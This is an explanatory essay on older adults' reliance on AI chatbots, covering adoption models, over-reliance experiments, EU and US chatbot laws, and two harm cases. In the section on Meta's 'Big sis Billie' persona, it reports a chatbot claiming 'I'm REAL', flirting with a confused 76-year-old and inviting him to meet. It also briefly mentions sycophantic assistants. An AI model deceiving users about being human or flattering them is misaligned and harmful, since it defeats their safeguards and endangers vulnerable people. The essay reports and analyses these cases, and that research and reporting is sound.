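The researchers found three main patterns: role play in fantasy worlds, emotional attachment, and endless loops of questions and answers. The third can develop without affection for the chatbot. People might even feel diligent because they keep asking for more information, but repeatedly asking the same assistant the same question doesn't verify its answer.

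### Few older participants

Hardly anyone of Joan and Peter's age took part in the MIT and OpenAI trial. The average age was 39.9, with a standard deviation of 11.6, so if ages followed a bell curve, only about 5 of the 981 people were over 70. Kirk and colleagues matched their sample to the census, as did Ibrahim and colleagues in their three-week trial. Both samples probably included many more older people, but the main results are averages across all ages. The Singapore study of the companion chatbot Ami Chat recruited people over 60, but measured their reactions after one session, before any habit could form.

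In Kirk and colleagues' sample, each extra year of age reduced the odds of having used AI for companionship or emotional support by about 2 percent. At that rate, a 75-year-old would have less than half the odds of a 35-year-old. Older people who do use it this way may have fewer alternatives. Some people who gave up AI in Zhao and colleagues' experiment turned to family, friends and colleagues for help, but a long-retired widower may have nobody to ask.

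## Two men harmed after trusting a chatbot

Researchers can't let trial participants act on an answer that might poison them, and they often exclude people who are seriously ill or confused. Most of what we know about serious harm therefore comes from incidents outside trials. Two accounts of such incidents, both involving older men, appeared in August 2025, one by hospital doctors and the other by a Reuters reporter.

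### Three months without table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to a hospital emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of psychiatric or other illness. At first he reported taking no medicines or supplements, but doctors worked out that he had been poisoning himself.

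One of the men had read that table salt (sodium chloride) is bad for people, and was surprised that all the advice was about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Bromide was once common in sedatives, and in the early twentieth century it may have contributed to as many as 8 percent of psychiatric admissions.

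During his first day in hospital the man grew more paranoid, began to hallucinate and tried to escape. Doctors held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic drug. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He stayed for three weeks, and two weeks after leaving he was still well without the drug.

His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him. They could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride, but the doctors think this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. He may not have mentioned that he planned to eat it, and he may have ignored a warning. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, it included bromide in its answer. It said that context matters, but gave no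 specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know.

Some later accounts are more definite than the evidence allows. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* says that ChatGPT suggested the swap, and that the doctors tested it by asking about removing chloride from the diet. The question the doctors reported didn't mention food. Recommending bromide as a food would be a much worse error than listing it as a chemical substitute. ChatGPT may have been capable of the worse error, since Futurism's *Bro Moment* reports that it readily recommended bromide when journalists at 404 Media asked it various questions about the two compounds. But the man may have asked different questions.

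OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. Under those terms, its services are not for diagnosing or treating illness, and users shouldn't rely on them as their only source of facts. A spokesperson added that the company's safety teams work to reduce the risks and train its products to encourage people to seek professional advice. The terms leave users to check the answers themselves. This man had read about salt before he asked ChatGPT, but his doctors don't mention whether he checked its answer afterwards.

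### Big sis Billie

Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in New Jersey, was 76 when he died. In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, Horwitz (2025) reconstructs his last days from interviews with his family and a transcript of his chats. A stroke in 2017 had ended his career. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife booked a dementia screening, but the earliest appointment was three months away. Apart from his family, his social life was mostly on Facebook, where he often messaged friends in Thailand late into the night.

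"Big sis Billie" was a chatbot persona that Meta, Facebook's owner, had created and offered in its Messenger app. Wongbandue's first message to it was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error, and the chatbot replied flirtatiously. He told it that he'd had a stroke and was confused, and that he liked it. It replied that its feelings for him went beyond sisterly love, and suggested meeting. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a New York address and a door code.

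On 25 March he packed a bag. His wife didn't know who he was going to see and feared that someone meant to rob him. She argued with him, put their daughter on the phone, accepted his suggestion of an errand to the hardware store and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who couldn't stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. At 8:45 that evening he jogged off towards the station. About half an hour later he fell near a university car park, injuring his head and neck. He died on 28 March.

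The transcript is only about a thousand words long. It begins with a notice that AI generates the messages and that some may be inaccurate, but the chatbot's first few replies pushed this off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed visible in small type under the persona's name. A blue tick, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the persona's picture. We don't know how he came across the chatbot, whether he noticed or understood the letters "AI", or why he fell.

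Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots tell people they were real. It did say that Big sis Billie was not Kendall Jenner, the celebrity whose likeness an earlier version had used. Horwitz had also obtained Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which did not stop them from claiming to be a person or proposing a meeting. According to his companion article, reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes in *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, the rules forbade definitive health advice in words such as "I recommend" but allowed a chatbot to describe healing crystals as a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer.

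After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed the passages that permitted romantic talk with children. It kept the passages that permitted false information and romantic role play with adults. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Big sis Billie was still inviting a Reuters reporter on dates.

### The seven predictors

The table sets out whether there is evidence that each UTAUT2 predictor played a part.

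| Predictor | The man who ate bromide | Wongbandue |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | Yes: he acted on the answer for three months | No: he wasn't using the chatbot to get anything done |
| Effort expectancy | Can't tell | Can't tell, though one stray letter started the chat |
| Social influence | No: the experiment was his own idea | No: his family didn't know about the chatbot |
| Facilitating conditions | Yes: he had access to ChatGPT | Yes: the chatbot was in an app he already used |
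| Hedonic motivation | Can't tell | Yes: he told the chatbot he liked it |
| Price value | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Habit | Can't tell | Yes for Messenger, can't tell for the chatbot |

Even the "yes" entries explain little. We infer that the first man thought ChatGPT was useful from the fact that he followed its answer, so using that belief to explain why he followed it would be circular. Access to the technology doesn't explain the harm either, because harmless conversations also require it.

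Wongbandue's enjoyment is easier to document, but he thought he was enjoying a woman's company. UTAUT2's survey questions are about a technology. If a researcher had asked him whether AI chatbots are fun, he might well have answered that he had never used one. A question about trust in AI would have had the same problem, since he could have distrusted AI completely and still believed Billie.

We also have no evidence that either man was a heavy user. Someone could read Wongbandue's whole transcript in about five minutes, and the other man may have needed only one conversation. On a measure of how often people use chatbots, both could have scored far below Peter, who asks ten questions a day. The 2012 prediction that habit matters most among older men may not apply to them, because it was about men with long experience of a technology, and we don't know that either man had it.

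UTAUT2 measures the intention to keep using a product. Both men had strong intentions, but about other things. One intended to give up chloride and the other to meet a woman.

### A plausible substitute and a false identity

Bromide is chemically similar to chloride and can replace it for some purposes, so it is a plausible answer to a question about replacing chloride. This makes the case hard to place among the four cells of right and wrong answers. If the man asked a general chemistry question, the answer may have been correct and he misapplied it, but if he asked about food, it was dangerously wrong. In either case, the harm came from an answer that lacked context. ChatGPT might have prevented the poisoning by asking what he wanted the substitute for or by warning him not to eat bromide.

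The same chemical similarity misled the hospital's equipment. Its chloride test also reacted to bromide, and gave a reading of 126 when the normal maximum is 108. The doctors had a routine calculation, the anion gap, that compares the main charged particles in the blood:

Anion gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate = 141 − 126 − 36 = −21

The result is normally positive, so the doctors suspected the chloride reading was wrong and consulted poison specialists and a medical reference. Like their patient, they had received a plausible wrong answer from a machine, but they had a second measurement that conflicted with it. The patient had no such check at home, and he felt well enough to carry on for three months.

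In Wongbandue's case, the harm came from a false claim to be a person, followed by an invitation. He tried to check by asking several times whether Billie was real, but he asked the chatbot itself. A false answer to this question does more harm than most errors because it also defeats other precautions. For example, a notice that AI messages may be inaccurate helps only someone who believes an AI is writing them.

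His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real. That seems likely, though he also resisted his wife, his children and the police. They couldn't tell him Billie was a chatbot, because they only found out when they opened his phone the next day. We can't tell how much his confusion contributed, and the Kobe experiment on chatbots' arguments is little help because nobody in it had dementia.

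### Could a survey have identified either man?

An adoption survey might have given the first man a high score for performance expectancy, but millions of other people would have had one too. As an invented example, suppose that ten in every million users come to serious harm each year by following a chatbot's advice, and that a survey flags the fifth of users with the highest scores for trust and usefulness. If that group included eight of the ten, it would also include nearly 200,000 people who came to no harm, so only one flagged person in 25,000 would be seriously harmed. Researchers could use such a survey to decide which groups to study, but a doctor couldn't use it to identify which patients were at risk.

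A questionnaire about knowledge would have recorded that he had studied nutrition, which might even have seemed reassuring, but those studies inspired his experiment. He also distilled his own water and kept to an extremely restrictive diet. These were more useful clues, but UTAUT2 doesn't measure either, and they stand out now because we know what happened. Plenty of people do both without poisoning themselves.

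Wongbandue might not have been in the sample. Surveys of users would have missed him if he didn't know he was using a chatbot, and some surveys of older adults exclude people with serious neurological illness. A questionnaire based on the senior technology acceptance model would have covered his health and memory, but only to predict whether he would accept a technology. His family had already noticed the important signs, so asking them would have been more informative than any questionnaire he filled in himself.

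Two cases can't show how common such harm is. Medical journals don't report on people who asked about bromide and then rang a pharmacist, or on most people whom a chatbot correctly sent to hospital. There is also no comparison group to show whether the two men would have been harmed without a chatbot. The first man had decided to give up chloride before he consulted ChatGPT, and might have found bromide through a search engine. Doctors have reported other recent cases of bromide poisoning from supplements and sedatives. Wongbandue might have fallen on another evening walk. Still, one well-documented case can disprove a general claim, and Wongbandue's death shows that serious harm doesn't require months of use or a conscious decision to trust AI.

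### Europe's ban on exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. Someone must sell, supply or use the system in the EU. The system must exploit one of these vulnerabilities. It must aim to distort a person's behaviour substantially, or have that effect. The distortion must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

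The company doesn't have to intend the harm. The Commission notes that older people may have reduced cognitive capacities without having dementia, so a diagnosis isn't needed. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under this ban, because anyone can be lonely.

Wongbandue lived in the United States, where the Act didn't protect him. In Dublin, the ban would have been in force for about seven weeks, but it might not have applied. The chatbot plainly changed his behaviour, and he died. Meta could argue that Billie flirted with everybody and so didn't exploit his condition in particular, and that nobody could have foreseen the fall. But he had told the chatbot about his stroke and confusion before it invited him over, and sending a confused man out to meet someone who doesn't exist is obviously risky.

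The ban on harmful manipulation and deception in Article 5(1)(a) may fit better, because it doesn't depend on age or disability. The Commission gives impersonating a person as a possible example, and so does *Prohibited practices*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. This ban also requires significant harm, but it could protect a lonely, healthy man of 50.

Neither ban would clearly cover the bromide case. The Commission's closest example is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and steers them into dangerous habits, such as exercising without rest or water. As far as anyone knows, ChatGPT only gave an incomplete answer, which can happen without any manipulation.

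Since 2 August 2026 the Act has also required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list avoiding over-reliance and helping people calibrate their trust as purposes of this rule. Companies must take account of older and disabled people whenever a chatbot is likely to reach them, which includes any product for the general public. The guidelines aren't binding, but they cover AI companions and call for disclosure that avoids deception throughout a conversation. If a chatbot later contradicted its own label, that would be hard to reconcile with the guidelines. The rule would not have helped the man who ate bromide, because he knew that ChatGPT was AI.

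A July 2026 revision of the Act kept the disclosure rule. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the revision also left the existing bans in force but postponed many duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

### American laws on companion chatbots

US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to maintain a human-like relationship with the user. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by mid-2026, but names only eleven. California's law took effect in January 2026. Oregon's and Washington's will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

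Most of these laws require a chatbot to disclose that it is AI, and several require reminders. New York's law requires a notice at the start and at least every three hours. Such a rule might not have helped Wongbandue, because he had already received a notice at the start and his exchange was short enough that the three-hour reminder might never have appeared. New Jersey, where he lived, also has a chatbot disclosure law, but The National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) notes that it isn't aimed at companion chatbots.

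The stricter rules mainly protect children. Washington's law restricts "manipulative engagement techniques", including imitating a romantic partner, but only for minors, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A 76-year-old man with suspected dementia would get the disclosure but not the protection from a chatbot imitating a romantic partner. Oregon's law lets people sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Since July 2026, Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals.

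## Interface trials that try to make people check answers

Disclosure rules may stop someone from mistaking a chatbot for a person, but Peter already knows his assistant is a machine and still takes its advice about pills without checking. A designer could put a warning under the answer, link to a source, or make him press a button before he continues. Researchers have tried all three, mostly in single sessions and on people much younger than Peter.

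### A warning and a source label for older adults

One trial, reported in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), did recruit older people. Between May and September 2025, the researchers showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 and over screenshots of a chatbot answering two questions, one about a travel or service decision and the other about poor sleep and daytime tiredness. The participants came from community centres, clinic waiting rooms and WeChat groups. Their average age was about 67, and four in ten had used an AI chatbot before.

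Half of them, chosen at random, saw the plain answers. The other half saw the same answers with the word "source" underneath and two or three small labels, such as "authoritative source A". Below the answers, they also saw a short warning that the answer might be incomplete or might not suit the reader's circumstances, with advice to check authoritative sources and consult a professional where appropriate.

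| Outcome | Plain answers | With label and warning |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to verify (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to rely (1–7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Opened a panel of source information | 27% | 42% |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| Usability and readability (1–7) | 5.40 | 5.39 |
| Mental effort (0–10) | 3.96 | 3.56 |

Only the rise in intention to verify and the fall in trustworthiness were statistically significant after adjusting for differences between the groups. The rise is about half a standard deviation, a reasonable effect for a few lines of text. But the warning had just advised people to cross-check the answer, prefer authoritative sources and consult someone qualified, and the questions were about whether they would do those things, so some may have been repeating the advice.

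About a third of the participants had a relative or an interviewer to help them with the survey. Among those who managed alone, intention to verify was 4.50 with the plain answers and 4.70 with the additions, a difference that was no longer significant after adjustment. Among those with help, the scores work out from the published averages to about 4.22 and 4.76, a difference more than twice as large. Helpers sometimes read the screen aloud, and a spoken warning may be harder to ignore than a printed one. But this group had only 66 people, so the larger difference could also be due to chance.

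The gap in opening the source panel, 42 percent against 27 percent, would be statistically significant without adjustment. But the group with the additions happened to include twice as many people with a college education, and once Yu and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, the gap could have been due to chance. Opening the panel also wasn't much of a check, because it sat below the survey questions and held only a brief neutral note. People who had just seen a mention of expandable source information in the screenshot may also have been more curious about the panel.

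The score for intention to rely also mixes reliance with use. Two of its three questions were about following the advice, but the third was about using the chatbot again for similar problems.

### An index of something else

Yu and colleagues combined the two intentions into a "trust calibration index":

Index = intention to rely − intention to verify (each in standard deviations)

The index fell from 0.29 to −0.29, which Yu and colleagues describe as an improvement in calibration. But calibrated trust has to follow the accuracy of the answers, which never varied. Every answer was cautious and free of planted errors, so nobody had a wrong answer to accept. A participant who gave the same ratings to an assistant that is right 99% of the time and to one that is right 60% of the time would get the same index for both, although that trust might be sensible in the first case and reckless in the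 second. Yu and colleagues concede that lower reliance on accurate answers may partly be under-trust.

The index also adds little to the first row of the table. Intention to verify rose by about 0.49 of a standard deviation and intention to rely fell by about 0.11, so roughly four-fifths of the change in the index comes from the rise in intention to verify, which that row already shows. Subtracting one intention from the other also treats relying and checking as opposites, so Joan, who does plenty of both, would get the same middling score as someone who does little of either.

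### Labels and real sources

The source labels led to no real citation. Yu and colleagues kept them generic so that people wouldn't take them for verified references, but "authoritative source A" still implies that an authority supports the answer, which would be misleading in a real product. *Just Checking* (2025), an essay on how people look for information, describes research by Li and Aral in which people trusted AI-generated content more when it came with citations, even if these were wrong or invented. In the Chinese trial, trustworthiness fell, so any such effect was smaller than that of the warning. Nobody saw the labels without the warning, so we can't tell what the labels did alone.

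Links to real sources do better. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults hard two-option questions, each with an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three real web pages, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
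|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources without explanations made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is what a remedy should do. But 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still gave the wrong answer 63 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for those who had links but opened none and about 80 percent for those who had no links. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with.

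Empty labels might do harm by making people more confident in wrong answers. On questions that Theta got wrong, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, and most of those final answers were wrong. The links in this experiment led to mostly accurate pages, but Kim and colleagues warn that junk sources or broken links might do more harm by making a bad answer look credible.

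### Explanations that are quick to check

Some explanations did reduce over-reliance, by accident. Three of Theta's wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the population as about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. Anyone can see that this is only about half, without knowing anything about Brazil. People accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3 percent of those with a consistent one.

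This fits the view that people check answers when the benefit is worth the effort. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five experiments with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working out the answer alone. An explanation that makes checking easier can lower acceptance of wrong answers without putting people off right ones, because right answers pass the check. Kim and colleagues couldn't test whether people would still accept right answers, because Theta's right answers contained no contradictions.

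Peter has no way to judge his assistant's explanation that his two pills leave the body by different routes. But if the assistant quotes the sentence about interactions from the leaflet in the box, he can check the quote against the leaflet in half a minute. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29, who liked quoted passages for this reason. Several had also followed chatbot links to websites that didn't exist.

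### A button to verify

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested verification tools on an assistant that spread misinformation. They told 477 people online that they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person picked a question from a list and got a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant was highly conversational for half the participants and less so for the rest. Each half was divided into four groups of about 60 people. One group had no way to verify the answer, one saw a small warning icon, one had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, and one could click the button if they wished.

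People trusted the more conversational assistant more, even when its answer was absurd. Liao and Sundar argue that this is because a chatty style suppresses people's usual assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. In an earlier conference abstract, apparently about the same experiment, they instead credited a feeling of social presence, so the effect is better established than its cause.

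The icon alone made no difference. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and that nearly half clicked when they had the choice. Those who chose to click may have been doubtful already, which would make the button look more effective than it was. The compulsory button avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to it. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, reports lower trust and perceived credibility in the groups with a button. He adds that the experiment detected no difference in people's sense of agency, meaning how much they felt in charge.

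Since the assistant gave only false answers, the experiment can't show whether the button lowers trust only in false answers or in all answers. Repeating it with true answers would distinguish the two, because the button should reassure people if it leads them to good evidence but would make them doubt even true answers if it only arouses suspicion.

The experiment also covers one question on one occasion. Trattner points out that a tool can improve people's judgments while they use it but leave them no better, or even worse, at judging new claims without it. He proposes testing people again later, on claims they haven't seen, with the AI switched off.

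### Standing warnings and stated doubts

Many chatbots permanently display a reminder that they can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compares such a disclaimer with two more elaborate interventions, in an experiment where about 400 Americans received advice that was bad half the time. One intervention highlighted the model's least certain words, and the other gave hints that stopped just short of the answer.

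On logic questions from a law school admission test, the disclaimer was the only remedy that significantly improved the balance between accepting good advice and accepting bad advice. The other two made people more likely to keep their own answers when the advice was wrong, but also tended to make them less likely to accept good advice. None of the three improved the balance when people estimated the number of objects in a picture. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) notes that, in the same experiment, people in some groups grew more confident after wrongly relying on the assistant or wrongly ignoring it.

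The disclaimer did best, which is a little surprising because the same sentence appears under every answer and so doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Any benefit must come from people reading more carefully, and that may not last. Each participant answered two questions of each type, whereas Peter would see the sentence about 300 times a month and would probably stop noticing it.

A statement of uncertainty can vary with the answer, so in principle it is more informative than a fixed message. Warren and colleagues tested several versions on 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one answer, which was either right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most people also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage. The researchers assigned the confidence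 level without regard to whether the answer was right.

Signs of low confidence reduced people's ratings of accuracy from 3.77 to 3.62 out of 5. The drop was about the same for right and wrong answers. Being wrong lowered an answer's rating by almost exactly as much as a sign of low confidence did, so people were evidently poor at spotting errors themselves.

Stated doubt therefore lowers acceptance of any answer it is attached to, and its value depends on how well an assistant can identify its own mistakes. Suppose, in an invented example, that an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and marks 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones as doubtful. If Peter rejects every marked answer, he avoids 40 errors but loses 95 right answers. If he checks the marked answers instead, he still catches the 40 errors, and makes 135 checks rather than 1,000.

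He would also have to understand the mark. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought a confidence of 85 percent meant the answer had an 85 percent chance of being right. Others thought it meant that 85 percent of the answer was right, or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the assistant had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the phrasing. In their review, Raees and Papangelis include displays of an AI's uncertainty among the remedies that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

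### Answering first

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer, or at least before they accept it. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which predates ChatGPT. Its 199 participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

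In the ordinary versions, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. Of the three forcing versions, one made people answer first and then let them revise, one made them click to see the suggestion, and one made them wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 64 percent of the time with the ordinary versions and 48 percent with the forcing ones. On the stricter measure of the complete swap, the figures were 30 and 26 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The three forcing versions didn't differ significantly from one another, so there is no evidence that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

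Over all the meals, people found the right ingredient about equally often with the ordinary versions (56 percent) and the forcing ones (57 percent). Forcing helped them a good deal when the AI was wrong, raising their accuracy from 8 to 27 percent, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right:

Ordinary versions, AI right = (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72 percent

Forcing versions, AI right = (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67 percent

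These figures are approximate because the published averages are adjusted. They suggest that forcing cut acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 points and of right ones by about 5.

Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the remedies that help. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of them with errors. Some first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and others had to say what would happen if a step changed. The first group accepted fewer flawed drafts than the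 second, but neither differed significantly from people who were asked no questions.

In that experiment's raw results, the group that looked for assumptions was the most accurate, but in the adjusted analysis it was the least accurate. The order of all four groups reversed, as did the comparison between drafts with and without errors. Individual differences are therefore an unconvincing explanation, and a coding mistake in one of the analyses is quite likely.

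Answering first won't give someone like Peter the knowledge he needs to check what the assistant says about his pills. It would help more with the pension form, where he has some idea of the rule. Most studies of reliance also have people answer first, which is itself a remedy for over-reliance, so they may underestimate how much people over-rely in ordinary use.

### Ease of use against checking

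UTAUT2 counts most of these remedies as defects. Suppose a compulsory pause lowers Peter's rating for ease by half a standard deviation and his enjoyment by a quarter. With the Hong Kong coefficients, his intention to keep using the assistant changes by:

−(0.50 × 0.16) − (0.25 × 0.23) = −0.14 of a standard deviation

The UTAUT2 equation doesn't include the wrong answers the user now rejects. They could raise performance expectancy, but only if he notices them and credits the assistant. He is more likely to find an error during the pause and think less of the product. A team that judged designs by their UTAUT2 scores would remove the pause.

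The Chinese trial seems to count against this, because usability ratings hardly changed and mental effort didn't rise. The adjusted estimate is compatible with a fall in usability of up to about 0.40 of a standard deviation. If usability is a proxy for effort expectancy, even that fall would lower intention by only 0.06 (0.40 × 0.16). So a short, legible warning probably reduces ease of use very little.

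But the participants were looking at screenshots, so they had nothing to click, no wait and no phone call to make. Any checking that the warning called for would have come later, along with its inconvenience. The trial shows that older people can read a few extra lines without trouble, but it didn't include the kind of friction that, according to the model, makes people less willing to use a technology. It also didn't measure enjoyment.

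The warning did lower perceived trustworthiness, by about 0.30 of a standard deviation. Trust had a coefficient of 0.23 in Li and Wei's survey of older Chinese adults and 0.711 in Choudhury and Shamszare's survey of American ChatGPT users, so an adoption model with trust added would predict a fall in intention of between 0.07 and 0.21. A team tracking predicted intention might remove the warning even though nobody had found it hard to use. In the trial, however, intention to rely on the chatbot, which included using it again, didn't clearly fall.

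Other experiments show the same conflict between what people like and what protects them. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but were not significantly less willing to use those versions often. The more participants wanted to use the system often, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. Ghosh and colleagues' participants found the what-if questions more helpful than the questions about assumptions, although the what-if group accepted more flawed drafts. Neither set of questions significantly increased mental load.

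Sometimes the popular design is also the better one. Kim and colleagues' participants preferred answers with both an explanation and sources to answers with sources alone, and they accepted more wrong answers that way (76.9 percent against 68.2). They also accepted more right ones. If the assistant is right on a share *p* of questions, the two designs give equal accuracy when:

79.9*p* + 23.1(1 − *p*) = 73.4*p* + 31.8(1 − *p*)

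This gives a *p* of about 0.57. If the assistant is right more often than that, people would get more answers right overall with the explanations. That is reason enough to show them for questions about bus times, but one wrong answer about pills may outweigh many right ones.

Slowing people down only some of the time can reduce the conflict. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forced pauses that appeared only when a user's trust was high reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. A ten-second "AI is thinking" message shown when trust was low did not reduce under-reliance. A team could likewise use trust ratings to decide when to interrupt, instead of trying to raise the ratings. It could also interrupt only on certain subjects. If one of Peter's ten daily questions is about medicine, the other nine answers could arrive without a pause. The assistant would have to recognise the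 medical question, though, which could be hard when the user leaves out context. The man who asked what could replace chloride, for example, may never have mentioned food.

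## What the cases show about the model and about measuring trust

UTAUT2 is much better at predicting how much people will use a technology than whether they will accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. The table compares the main cases. "No prediction" means that the model's equations have no bearing on the outcome, so the result is not evidence for or against the model.

| Case | What researchers measured | What UTAUT2 would lead one to expect | What happened | Was the model right? |
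|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile internet users in Hong Kong | Use four months later | Habit, intention and resources predict use | They explained 35% of the variance, or 52% with moderators | Right |
| Students and generative AI (2026 meta-analysis) | Intention to use it | Usefulness and ease raise intention | Average coefficients of 0.33 and 0.21, varying widely | Right on average |
| Later tests of habit and age | Whether habit matters more with age | Yes, especially for experienced older men | Pooled effect of 0.04, from two studies | Not confirmed |
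| Older Americans who hesitate over technology | Their reasons | Doubts about usefulness, ease or cost | About half named trust, privacy and security | Incomplete |
| UK trial of personal advice | Whether people followed GPT-4o's advice | Intention predicts behaviour | It did, but nobody knows how much of the advice was wrong | Right about following, no prediction about errors |
| Shaw and Nave's puzzles | Acceptance of planted wrong answers | Nothing | People followed 79.8% of them in the first experiment | No prediction |
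| Pitts and colleagues' programming students | Acceptance of planted wrong suggestions | Nothing | Beliefs about AI beforehand didn't predict it | No prediction |
| Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasters | Choice between a model and a human | People choose the tool they think more useful | Those who saw the model err chose it less, though it was more accurate | Partly right, using beliefs held after the errors |
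| Kirk and colleagues' warm and cold chatbots | Liking and wanting over four weeks | The two rise and fall together | Mostly, but 23% of people wanted the chatbot more and liked it less | Mostly right |
| Sycophantic assistants | Willingness to reuse them, and errors | People return to what they enjoy | People preferred them, and novice programmers kept their misconceptions | Right about use, no prediction about errors |
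| Buçinca and colleagues' forced pauses | Willingness to use the system, and errors | Less ease, less willingness | No significant drop in willingness, and fewer errors accepted | Not confirmed for use, no prediction about errors |
| The man who ate bromide, and Wongbandue | Serious harm | Nothing | Harm that may have followed very little use | No prediction |

UTAUT2's predictions were right, or mostly right, where the outcome was use or the intention to use. The two results marked "not confirmed" are weak evidence against the model, since one comes from two studies and the other from an experiment with 199 people. These cases don't refute UTAUT2, and it would be unfair to fault Venkatesh and colleagues for not explaining other outcomes when they set out to explain use. But a high adoption score is not evidence that people rely on an assistant well.

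### Why use and over-reliance are separate

Suppose researchers perfected UTAUT2 until it explained 100 percent of the variance in use. They would know that Joan and Peter each ask about 300 questions a month. To work out how many errors each of them accepts, they would need two more numbers:

Errors accepted = questions asked × share of answers that are wrong × over-reliance rate

If 5 percent of the answers are wrong, Joan and Peter each receive 15 wrong answers. Peter accepts all 15, while Joan accepts three, an over-reliance rate of 20 percent. This rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent at the same level of use, so even a perfect prediction of use would not predict over-reliance.

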